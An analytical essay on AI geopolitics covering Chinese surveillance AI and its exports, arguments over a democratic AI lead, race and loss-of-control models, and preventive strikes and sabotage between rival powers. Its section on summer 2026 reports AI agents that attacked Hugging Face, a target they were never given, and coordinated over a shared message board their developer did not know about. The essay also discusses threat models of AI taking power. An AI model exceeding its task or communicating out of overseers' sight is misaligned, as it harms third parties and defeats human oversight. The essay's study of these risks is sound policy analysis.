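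Two further checks make it more likely that the AI was responsible. Cameras without AI did not reduce unrest, and neither did AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools. Still, the estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the analysis it is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

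The study's hiring data are the closest thing to direct evidence that AI replaces enforcers. Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. AI took over some of the surveillance work, but officers still made the arrests.

Repression also helped China's AI industry. Companies that won their first security contract in an area with recent unrest were making about ten more software products two years later, an increase of 49%, many of them for commercial customers. The police could give them money and huge amounts of video to train on. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. China built this industry before ChatGPT existed and without a lead in frontier AI.

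### Sales of surveillance AI to other countries

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a later study by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), tracked these exports and found 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021, mostly from company websites and news reports. Chinese companies made 250 of them, slightly more than the 215 made by American companies.

The bigger difference was in who bought the technology. The researchers separated mature democracies from all other countries, using a standard scale of democracy. Relative to its exports of other advanced technology, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American companies showed no such pattern. A few of them had banned some of these sales, beginning with Microsoft in 2018, but the Chinese pattern predates those bans.

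Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more from China when they faced unrest at home. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest made a Chinese deal in the same year 7 to 10 percentage points more likely. Mature democracies did not respond this way. The quality of elections also tended to fall in the countries that bought a lot during unrest. Of the 21 heaviest buyers among the autocracies and weak democracies, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 lighter buyers. The sample is very small, however, and if the purchases had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 11% of the time.

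In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic states as fact that Chinese exports have helped foreign autocrats stifle dissent and stay in power. Beraja and colleagues are more careful, and think the purchases and the worse elections may both result from a ruler's decision to tighten control. The same governments were also buying more Chinese weapons at the time.

Elections in autocracies and weak democracies seem to have deteriorated about as much when governments bought American surveillance AI during unrest as when they bought Chinese systems, although the American estimate is less certain. This complicates the case for the strategy. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that leadership in AI will help determine whether the technology promotes democracy or repression. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) supports exporting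 the full range of American AI, from chips to applications. That could take customers away from Chinese companies, but it would protect people in the buying countries only if sellers refused some governments or limited how they could use the technology.

### Language models as censors and informers

Police can use facial recognition to identify who went to a protest, and language models to read what millions of people write and pick out those who might organise the next one. Anthropic says that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents and hack foreign governments, but gives no figures for how much it does so or how well it works.

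A Chinese dataset that leaked in early 2025 contained 133,000 pieces of text, including complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police. It was apparently meant to help a language model find politically sensitive posts. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT for help with a surveillance tool. The users said the tool searched Western social media for calls to protest against China and reported them to the Chinese authorities.

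The tool in the second case seems to have run at least partly on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, so the tool's developers did not need a Chinese model or the best one in the world. Neither case shows how well the technology worked, but a censorship model can be useful even if it makes many mistakes, because a government loses very little by deleting harmless posts.

### What might make AI repression fail

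Rulers who govern by fear have trouble finding out what people think, because citizens hide their opinions and officials tell their superiors what they want to hear. An AI system trained on what these people say may learn mostly what people say when they are afraid. Amodei expects powerful AI to detect people's real opinions by combining clues from billions of conversations, but nobody knows yet whether it could.

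The Xinjiang system suggests that automation can make the problem worse. Officials who are scored on completed tasks have a reason to complete them, whether or not the reports are true. Human Rights Watch found that many, perhaps most, of the behaviours the system flagged had no clear connection with terrorism or extremism. A government could therefore wrongly flag people and terrorise a whole region without finding the conspiracy it was looking for.

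Successful repression may also deprive a government of useful information. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues mention a theory that Beijing tolerates news of local unrest because it reveals problems that local officials would prefer to hide. If the police use AI to prevent protests, a corrupt mayor can stay in office longer and do more damage. Better surveillance of the mayor might make up for the lost information, but only if Beijing can trust the people who run it.

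Authoritarian governments also have reason to worry about language models, which can produce output that nobody planned. Chinese rules from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to incite subversion. Developers can train a model to avoid forbidden subjects, but this training is not hard to undo in an open-weight model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that answers questions on subjects the original avoided, including the killings around Tiananmen Square.

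Fear of AI gives the Chinese government a reason to restrict the chatbots its citizens use. It gives much less reason to restrict a model the police use to read intercepted messages, because that model never has to interact with the public. People in China might therefore end up with worse AI while the police get the best available.

### Could AI carry free information into closed societies?

Amodei's more hopeful idea is that AI could weaken dictators by giving their citizens information that the government cannot block. Anders Corr (2025), a political analyst who publishes the *Journal of Political Risk*, develops this idea in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*. He wants democracies to offer China the civilian benefits of AI if it stops its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. In his plan, AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and better-informed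 citizens would build a political movement strong enough to achieve democratic reforms. He also thinks Beijing might lift censorship voluntarily if the benefits were large enough.

The plan is attractive because it is peaceful and leaves the choice of government to the Chinese people. But it requires democracies to have a monopoly on the most powerful AI, and Corr does not explain how the AI would get past the censors. A user in Shanghai reaches a chatbot in an American data centre over the same network as any other foreign website, and the Chinese government already knows how to block such sites. As with Amodei's version, Chinese leaders would also have to accept a bargain that is meant to end in their removal.

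Anthropic's own policy works against using AI to inform people in China. Chhabra told the senators that the company prohibits access to its models from China, and since September 2025 also from companies anywhere that are majority-owned by firms based there. Anthropic has security reasons for the ban, because Chinese companies might use its models to improve their own. But the ban also shuts out a student in China who wants to read about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. A coalition that wanted AI to inform people in China would have to let them use it, and accept that some users would work for Chinese laboratories or the state.

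An open-weight model avoids part of this problem. Once someone has copied it onto a computer, it can answer questions without an internet connection, so censors can't block access to it. The best open-weight models are too large for most home computers, but smaller ones can answer many questions about history. Most well-known open-weight models come from Chinese companies, although Anthropic says these companies now seem to be keeping their best work private. The stick-and-carrot strategy, which depends on restricting access to the best AI, does little to make more open-weight models available.

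Even if the information arrived, it might not change much, because many people under a dictatorship already know that their government lies to them. But they often lack a way to organise without the police finding out, and AI surveillance makes organising secretly harder.

### From the threat to the strategy

If the coalition got two years ahead of China, its lead could matter a great deal in a war, where the outcome depends on how much better one side's weapons are than the other's. For repression, the Chinese police only need AI that is good enough to control people who have none. If Chinese companies can build or copy such a model, the police can use it against a dissident in Urumqi even if American companies have a better one.

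China probably already has good enough models for basic surveillance. If everyone in the country spoke 16,000 words a day and all of it were recorded and transcribed, DeepSeek's R1 could process the text on about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running day and night at 40% of their top speed. R1 performs about 74 billion calculations for each word or piece of a word it processes. The chips would have cost about $2 billion at their 2022 price. Installing the microphones and transcribing the speech would be harder, and the model would still misinterpret a lot of what was said. But no plausible chip control would keep China below that level of computing power.

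Amodei sees part of this problem. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warns that even a balance of power could leave the world divided into blocs that could repress their own people but not conquer one another, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He also says AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome inside China. He argues that a coalition with a clear lead could do better than a balance of power because it could contain autocracies and limit their abuses.

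History gives some reason to doubt that a democratic lead would stop this repression. When the camps in Xinjiang opened, the United States already had a stronger military than China and far better chips. In 2020 it imposed sanctions on Chen Quanguo, the region's party secretary, as Human Rights Watch had recommended. The sanctions may have made the campaign harder to carry out, but neither they nor the American lead prevented or reversed it. Powerful AI could give the coalition a much larger advantage than the United States had then. The coalition would still have to threaten a nuclear-armed government over how it treats its own citizens, or offer it something it values more than its control over them.

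The best reply is Anthropic's argument that frontier models will make repression cheaper, far more pervasive and more sophisticated than it is now. This is plausible. The Xinjiang system needed large numbers of officials to question people and follow up on their answers, which is one reason a government might hesitate to extend it to the whole country. A frontier model could conduct the interviews, compare each answer with everything the person had said over ten years and write the case file. Chip controls would also have more effect on this kind of repression than on existing surveillance, because investigating a billion people, or giving each of them a persuasive AI companion, takes much more computing power than reading what they say.

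So a lead could spare people in China the most complete form of repression, but perhaps not for long. In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, China gets models comparable to that year's newest American ones in 2029 or 2030. If those models are good enough to replace the secret police, China will be able to do so a year or two later, however far ahead the Americans are by then. To prevent this, the coalition would have to keep China's models below that level permanently, or use the delay to change what the Chinese government does.

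Amodei suggests several ways to use the time, including having democratic intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside" and establishing an international taboo against the worst uses of AI. The taboo would take few resources and might influence countries that care about their reputation, but China has already accepted years of condemnation over Xinjiang. The intelligence operations might do more, though a government that feels under attack from within usually watches its people more closely.

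The case for a lead is stronger for people outside China. A coalition that is ahead could stop an authoritarian state from conquering its neighbours and extending its surveillance to them. A lead also directly addresses Amodei's greatest fear, a single worldwide dictatorship. It would be less useful against exports of today's surveillance systems, since China became good at making them through police contracts and police data, without the world's best AI. Restrictions on particular companies and products are better suited to limiting those exports, and they do not depend on having a lead.

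Amodei also suggests that people may be unable to accept autocracy once powerful AI exists, just as feudalism became unworkable after the industrial revolution. If so, containing the Chinese government would not be enough, and the coalition would eventually have to see it replaced. Chinese leaders who read that passage would have little reason to believe that the coalition's military superiority was only for defence.

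## The objection that racing makes loss of control more likely

The case for a democratic lead assumes that whoever builds powerful AI first will be able to control it. If nobody can, it matters much less which country builds it. Max Tegmark, whose MIT research group works on AI safety, raised this objection in *The Hopium Wars* in October 2024, the same month as Amodei's essay. He calls the entente strategy a "suicide race", meaning that both sides lose as soon as either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

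### Tegmark's argument step by step

The argument has four steps:

1. If the West scales quickly, China will almost certainly do the same.
2. Once both are racing, both will cut corners on safety.
3. AGI will then probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it.
4. An AI that nobody controls would take power from the country that built it as well as from its rivals.

The last step is the least disputed. As Tegmark points out, Amodei and Aschenbrenner also believe AI smarter than people could take over. But they expect to keep control of theirs.

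The argument depends most on the third step. Around 2014, most AI researchers thought something as capable as GPT-4 was decades away, so AGI may also come sooner than people expect. Control has proved harder than many researchers hoped. Tegmark says most alignment work only trains a language model not to say harmful things, which he compares to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, code and other tools, and says research on controlling such combinations has barely begun.

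A reader commented under the essay that only one of many possible approaches to alignment has to work, and proposed training a model on examples of human values before it became too capable. Tegmark answered that this plan included neither a proof nor even a numerical limit on the risk. That was a fair objection to one plan, but it doesn't show that the alignment problem would stay unsolved until AGI arrived.

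The first step has held up less well. American companies scaled quickly for the next two years, yet Beijing made no concerted push for AGI. Chinese companies kept building better models, but they might have done that without a Western push. So a Western push does not "virtually guarantee" a Chinese one, at least not one led by the state. This also weakens the case for the strategy, because a country has less reason to race if its rival's government isn't racing.

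### Tool AI under national safety standards

Tegmark wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with *tool AI*, which he defines as AI that people can control and use for specific goals. His examples include self-driving cars, personalised teaching and the kind of medical research tool whose makers had just won a Nobel Prize. He also counts today's military AI as tool AI, because commanders don't want to lose control of their weapons. A coalition that followed his plan could therefore keep this part of the stick.

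Each country would set safety standards for AI, as it already does for drugs and aircraft, and companies could sell any tool that met them. Tegmark wants a numerical safety guarantee for AGI. Regulators expect a jet engine to fail less than once in a million hours and a nuclear reactor to melt down less than once in a million years. Nobody can calculate such a figure for AGI, so his standard amounts to a ban until someone can calculate one. The ban would cover development as well as sale, because an uncontrollable system could do harm before it was sold.

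The plan is attractive mainly because it doesn't have to start with a treaty. The United States and China would each adopt standards to protect their own people. The two countries could later harmonise those standards and press others to follow. Tegmark thinks AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for.

But self-interest leads both governments to a ban only if both believe that AGI would escape their control. A government that trusted its own engineers would see its rival's ban as an opportunity. Regulators would also have trouble deciding what counts as a tool. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 had a specific task in a test, but they still attacked a target nobody had given them.

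### Two academic versions of the objection

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing by starting from its supporters' own assumption that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. They accept this assumption for the sake of argument and ask what it implies about control.

An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of its own country if it got out of control. Losing control would also be more likely under the conditions that could give one side a decisive advantage. If AI improved gradually, rivals would keep up, so the advantage would have to come from a very rapid jump in ability, perhaps because AI was improving itself. Control methods that worked before the jump might fail after it, and researchers would have very little time to find new ones.

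Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects a large advantage from winning the race to superintelligence should also expect a danger of losing control of it, though they don't estimate how likely that is. They add that a race could lead to war, and that even a controlled superintelligence could give a few people enough power to end democracy.

This is a strong argument against Aschenbrenner, who expects exactly such a jump. It would be weaker against a coalition that wanted only somewhat better drones and cyberdefences than its rivals. But Amodei's comparison with medieval swordsmen facing US Marines suggests he means something much closer to Aschenbrenner's idea.

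Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, broaden the objection. They describe five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

- an AI with the wrong goals seizes power;
- a person or group uses an obedient AI to seize power;
- a country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI;
- a series of smaller shocks breaks down the systems that society depends on;
- people hand over one decision after another to AI until they no longer run their own society.

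Making AI obedient deals only with the first of these. The others also require laws, agreements and institutions, which a race leaves less time to build.

Racing also makes technical safety research less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as AI stays below the capability level its developers know how to handle. Tests can show developers that they are about to pass that level, but this only helps if they can stop. A developer under too much competitive pressure to stop gains little from testing models for dangerous abilities or auditing them for hidden goals. And if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation before a more capable one replaces it.

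Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study. Amodei thinks that pausing in 2023, when the first calls for a pause came, would have been like trying to learn about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He may be right about 2023, but researchers can need better models without needing them quickly. Slower development would still let them study every generation eventually, and would give them longer with each one.

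### Are countries trapped in a race?

Many supporters of racing see AI as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. Katzke and Futerman, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, think it is instead a *trust dilemma*, in which each country would rather hold back as long as it can trust the other to do the same.

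Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue from one to the other in three steps. They score the outcomes only to rank them, and revise the scores as the argument proceeds. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one country.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | Its rival races alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
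| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first three rows, a country never does worse by racing. Even in the third, where racing alone is no better than mutual restraint, any doubt that the rival will hold back is a reason to race, because being in a two-way race (1) is better than being left behind (0). Only the last row is a trust dilemma. So a country has reason to hold back only if it believes both that a race is dangerous and that cooperation could work.

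With the scores in the last row, a country should hold back even if it isn't certain its rival will, as long as it thinks the chance is more than one in three. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections that are far from perfect could still make an agreement possible.

Supporters of a lead worry most about a rival that will race no matter what. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain it faces such a rival, because they consider that certainty unrealistic. They argue that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

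Other models produce conflicting results. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players keep racing however large the catastrophe, as long as it would hit all of them, because a country that holds back would still suffer from a disaster its rival caused. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Game theory can show which assumptions lead to a race, but not which ones Washington and Beijing hold.

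### A mathematical model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalizes the claim that competitors will neglect safety. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

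Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so its expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But there is a 1/*n* chance that it would have won anyway, in which case the reduction only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The expected loss is therefore ε/*n*. Teams stop reducing safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least as large as *en*.

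If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it.

The table gives the chance of disaster from these formulas when μ = 1. At that value, the largest possible gap in capability matters as much as the difference between full safety and none.

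| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk of losing control here. But adding teams can lower that risk if each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

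Knowing more about rivals also raises the risk in the table, because a team that finds out it is only just behind has a reason to take risks. A later model, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, qualifies this result, since rivals compete harder when they learn that they are close but less when they learn that they are far apart. In this model, races are also generally more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to decide the winner.

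Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that their model leaves out a great deal. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it as a static game in which a disaster affects everyone equally. The teams choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to new evidence, sign an agreement, steal each other's work or cut off each other's supply of chips. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, but some safety work should help a company win, because customers and generals both want AI that does what they tell it. The model therefore shows how teams that all want to avoid a disaster could still make one likely, but its percentages are not forecasts.

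### How much extra risk would be worth taking?

A team's enmity in the model depends on how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. The reader who replied to Tegmark thought this comparison was crucial to the entente strategy. He understood Amodei to put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25%, and guessed that Amodei would put the chance of lasting authoritarianism at 50 to 75% if nobody acted to prevent it.

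A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows why this matters. Racing pays only if *a* × *v* is greater than *r*, where:

- *a* is how much racing reduces the chance of an authoritarian lead;
- *v* is how bad that lead would be, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as bad as losing control of AI);
- *r* is how much racing increases the chance of losing control.

Suppose racing would reduce the chance of an authoritarian lead from 50% to 20%, so *a* = 0.3, and that such a lead would be 40% as bad as losing control, so *v* = 0.4. Their product is 0.12, so racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than 12 percentage points to the chance of losing control.

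| Assumption | *a* | *v* | Break-even *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| The dictatorship would be worldwide and permanent | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| People would eventually overthrow it | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| China responds by racing too, so the West gains less | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

Someone who shares Amodei's fear of a permanent dictatorship could accept nine times as much added risk of losing control as someone who expects the dictatorship to fall. If Tegmark is right that a Western push sets off a Chinese one, racing does less to prevent an authoritarian lead and adds more to the risk of losing control.

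In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the US government considers being at China's mercy as bad as extinction (*v* = 1), it would accept up to 20 percentage points of added risk, so it decides to build. Its citizens, or the rest of humanity, might choose differently. The physicist Arthur Compton said of the first atomic test that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

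Supporters of the strategy can also question *r*, which covers only the risk that racing adds. If China would build an uncontrollable AI anyway, American restraint wouldn't prevent a loss of control. And if American developers were more careful than Chinese ones, an American lead could make losing control less likely. In that case *r* would be negative, and there would be no trade-off.

### Would a comfortable lead allow more caution?

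Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both argue that a country can be careful when it is far ahead but not when the race is close. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this argument. When capabilities are public and enmity is at its maximum, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one that is 0.6 ahead chooses 0.6.

Tegmark objects that scaling quickly to get ahead puts pressure on the leader's own safety work. This objection applies much less to chip controls, which slow the rival without requiring the leader to skip any tests. But chip controls may also make the rival more hostile. If the coalition doubled both its lead and the enmity between the two sides, the leader's safety level in the model would not change.

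A bigger problem is that the lead in the model is a developer's lead over its nearest competitor, in any country. OpenAI's closest competitors are Anthropic and Google. If all three are two years ahead of China but only weeks apart, each is still in a close race. Only a law or an agreement among the companies could get them to use their lead over China to proceed more cautiously.

A rival left far behind might also attack before it lost. Katzke and Futerman conclude that China would be patient only if it thought it could win, so the race would have to be too close to leave any time for safety.

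### The incidents of summer 2026

Loss of control became a more concrete worry after the attack on Hugging Face. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board. The company discovered this only after the attack, and many people became far more alarmed as the details came out. Amodei wrote that similar but less serious incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

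In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei called for a slowdown a few days later, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Agreeing in public required little of them, and in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin warned that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

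The incidents support Tegmark's third step, since one of the world's leading AI companies didn't know what its own systems were doing. The careless developer was American, which also makes it harder to assume that democracies are more careful and that their lead would therefore reduce the risk. But the incidents don't show that rivalry with China was to blame, because OpenAI was also competing with other American companies.

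Amodei accepted much of the objection by calling for a slowdown, but not the claim that both sides lose no matter who builds powerful AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejected a pause, said he believed that people could build AI safely, and insisted that authoritarian states must not build it first. He also acknowledged a tension in Anthropic's position, since being ahead gives a company more influence on its competitors' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field.

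In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong. Amodei could answer that a country can be both ahead and careful. But that country would have to decide how much of its lead to give up for safety, which depends on how long the safety work will take.

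Amodei thinks the extra year or two he hopes to gain could greatly reduce the risk. But Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants might be long enough for the safety work if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, the coalition would use up its whole lead and still not know how to control what it was building.

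## The objection that a rival facing defeat may strike first

Even a coalition that knew how to control powerful AI would have to get through the period before its lead became decisive. China would still have a large army, skilled hackers and nuclear weapons, but its leaders might expect these to lose much of their value within a year or two. That would give them a reason to launch a *preventive attack*, which a state makes because it expects to be much weaker later.

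People in democracies have also considered striking first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, but Japan did attack the United States in December 1941, a few months after Washington cut off its oil. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller gives this as an example of desperation driving a state into a disastrous war. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in AI would feel the same desperation.

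### The security dilemma and the commitment problem

States can end up at war even if they all only want to be safe. When one buys weapons to protect itself, its neighbours feel less safe and buy weapons too. Political scientists call this the *security dilemma*. According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, an article on the work of the political scientist Robert Jervis, its severity depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

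AI makes the second of these very difficult. A model that finds bugs for its owner to fix can also find them for an attacker to use, and a data centre looks the same from above whether people use it to design medicines or drones. Sarah Kreps adds in her chapter of the collection that progress in AI is hidden in code and data, so rivals can't count it as they once counted missiles.

The coalition might ease the security dilemma by convincing China that it had no plans to attack. That would not solve the *commitment problem*, which Fearon described in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In this problem, both sides fight even though they understand each other's aims and strength perfectly, because the weaker side cannot rely on a promise about the future.

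Fearon asks why rivals go to war at all, since war is so destructive that both should do better by dividing whatever they are fighting over roughly as a war would have divided it. They may fail to agree because each knows things the other doesn't and has a reason to bluff. In 1903 Russia refused repeated Japanese offers of compromise because its leaders thought Japan would not dare to attack. When Japan decided on war the following February, its chief of staff put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty, but the Japanese could not have proved this to the Russians without giving away how they planned to win. A government with a secret AI weapon would have the same difficulty.

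More information would help with bluffing but not with the commitment problem, because there is no world government to make states keep their word. A state that is about to become much stronger can offer a generous deal today, but it will be able to demand a new one once it is stronger. Its rival knows this and may decide to fight while it still has a chance. Powell (2006) found the same basic mechanism in *preemptive* attacks, in which a state tries to strike its enemy first.

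*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, applies this to superintelligence. States usually keep treaties because they would lose trade and allies by breaking them, but by definition nobody could impose such losses on a country with a decisive strategic advantage. A rival might prefer a share of the wealth that superintelligence creates to the risk of nuclear war, but it could not make the winner hand that share over.

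This is a serious problem for the last step of Amodei's 2024 plan. The coalition isolates its worst adversaries before offering them the bargain. They are most likely to accept it then, but the coalition would also have the least reason to keep its side.

### A worked illustration

This example uses invented numbers to show when waiting stops being worthwhile. Two states are in dispute over something worth 1 a year, such as control of a sea route, and the winner of a war would keep it forever. Each state values a benefit next year at 0.9 of the same benefit this year, so keeping the whole prize forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10 in total. A war reduces each side's total by 0.5.

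The weaker side would win a war today with probability 0.4, so fighting is worth 3.5 to it (0.4 × 10 − 0.5) and 5.5 to the stronger side (0.6 × 10 − 0.5). If they split the prize 40–60 every year instead, they would get 4 and 6, and both would be better off.

Now suppose that AI will cut the weaker side's chance of winning to 0.1 by next year. A war would then be worth only 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 = 0.5 to it. The stronger side could cut the weaker side's share to 0.05 a year, which is also worth 0.5, without giving it a reason to fight. To keep the peace today, the stronger side can offer at most all of this year's prize, which is worth 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45 to the weaker side, while attacking now is worth 3.5, so it attacks.

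| Assumption | Attacking now | Waiting (at most) | What the weaker side does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will cut its chance to 0.1 | 3.5 | 1.45 | Attacks |
| AI will cut its chance only to 0.35 | 3.5 | 3.7 | Waits |
| AI will cut its chance to 0.1, but it has a guaranteed share of 0.28 a year from next year | 3.5 | 3.52 | Waits |
| AI will cut its chance to 0.1, but war costs each side 3.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Waits |

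The third row shows the carrot, a guaranteed share of about 0.28 a year. This keeps the peace even though it is well below the 0.4 that the weaker side could reasonably ask for today, but only if the weaker side believes the guarantee. If it thought the stronger side had a 50% chance of keeping its word and would otherwise give it the minimum of 0.05, the promised share would have to rise to about 0.51. If it thought the chance was below 24%, even a promise of the whole prize would not keep the peace.

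The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If the weaker side's chance of winning fell from 0.4 to 0.1 in six equal yearly steps, it would never gain by attacking, because the stronger side could always compensate it for each year's decline from that year's prize. The most dangerous lead therefore comes from a sudden jump, such as AI rapidly improving itself.

The coalition would face the same temptation when its lead was about to end. Suppose it could win a war with probability 0.9 this year but only 0.6 next year, when its rival will have equally good AI. Fighting now is worth 8.5 to the coalition and waiting at most 5.95. This matters for Amodei's plan because he was willing to rely on a temporary lead. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) think a preventive war over AI is improbable, but that a state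 is more likely to start one to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly.

The illustration oversimplifies war. A strike on data centres would not win China the prize, and might delay American AI by only a year or two. It might also be much less damaging than a full war, unless the United States retaliated.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack could itself keep the peace. If every state knows that its rivals would sabotage any attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, none will try. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which each superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack.

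They describe a ladder of increasingly violent steps:

1. Spies find out what a rival's AI developers are doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training of a model, so that it turns out disappointing. The Stuxnet computer worm did something similar to Iran's nuclear programme.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station.
4. Missiles hit the data centre or its power supply.
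5. The attacker threatens or strikes targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect its AI project. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. Iran has already bombed data centres, hitting Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

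They therefore reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. They expect that China would move to stop it, whether out of fear of American domination or of an American loss of control. Instead of dominance, they propose a "Multipolar Strategy" in which the superpowers deter each other from seeking a monopoly, cooperate to keep dangerous AI and chips from terrorists, and use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces.

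Much of this is compatible with Amodei's plan, including the tight control of chips and the investment in drones. But unlike Amodei, Hendrycks and colleagues want both superpowers to remain vulnerable. Eric Schmidt contributed to both approaches. He co-wrote the call for "coalition defense" only three months before *Superintelligence Strategy* came out.

Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), soon criticised the idea in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argued that the threat was not believable, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that there was no obvious point at which to attack. They also warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government would watch the other's laboratories with near-paranoia and might start a war over a misunderstanding.

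The lack of a clear threshold for attacking is a stronger objection to sabotage than the number of targets. A saboteur who only wanted to stop the leading project would not have to destroy hundreds of data centres. But three American companies are nearly level at the frontier, so China would have to disrupt all of them, perhaps repeatedly, and each attack would increase the risk of discovery. It would also have to know when to begin, because attacking at the first sign of progress would risk war over a model that posed no threat, and waiting for proof might leave it too late.

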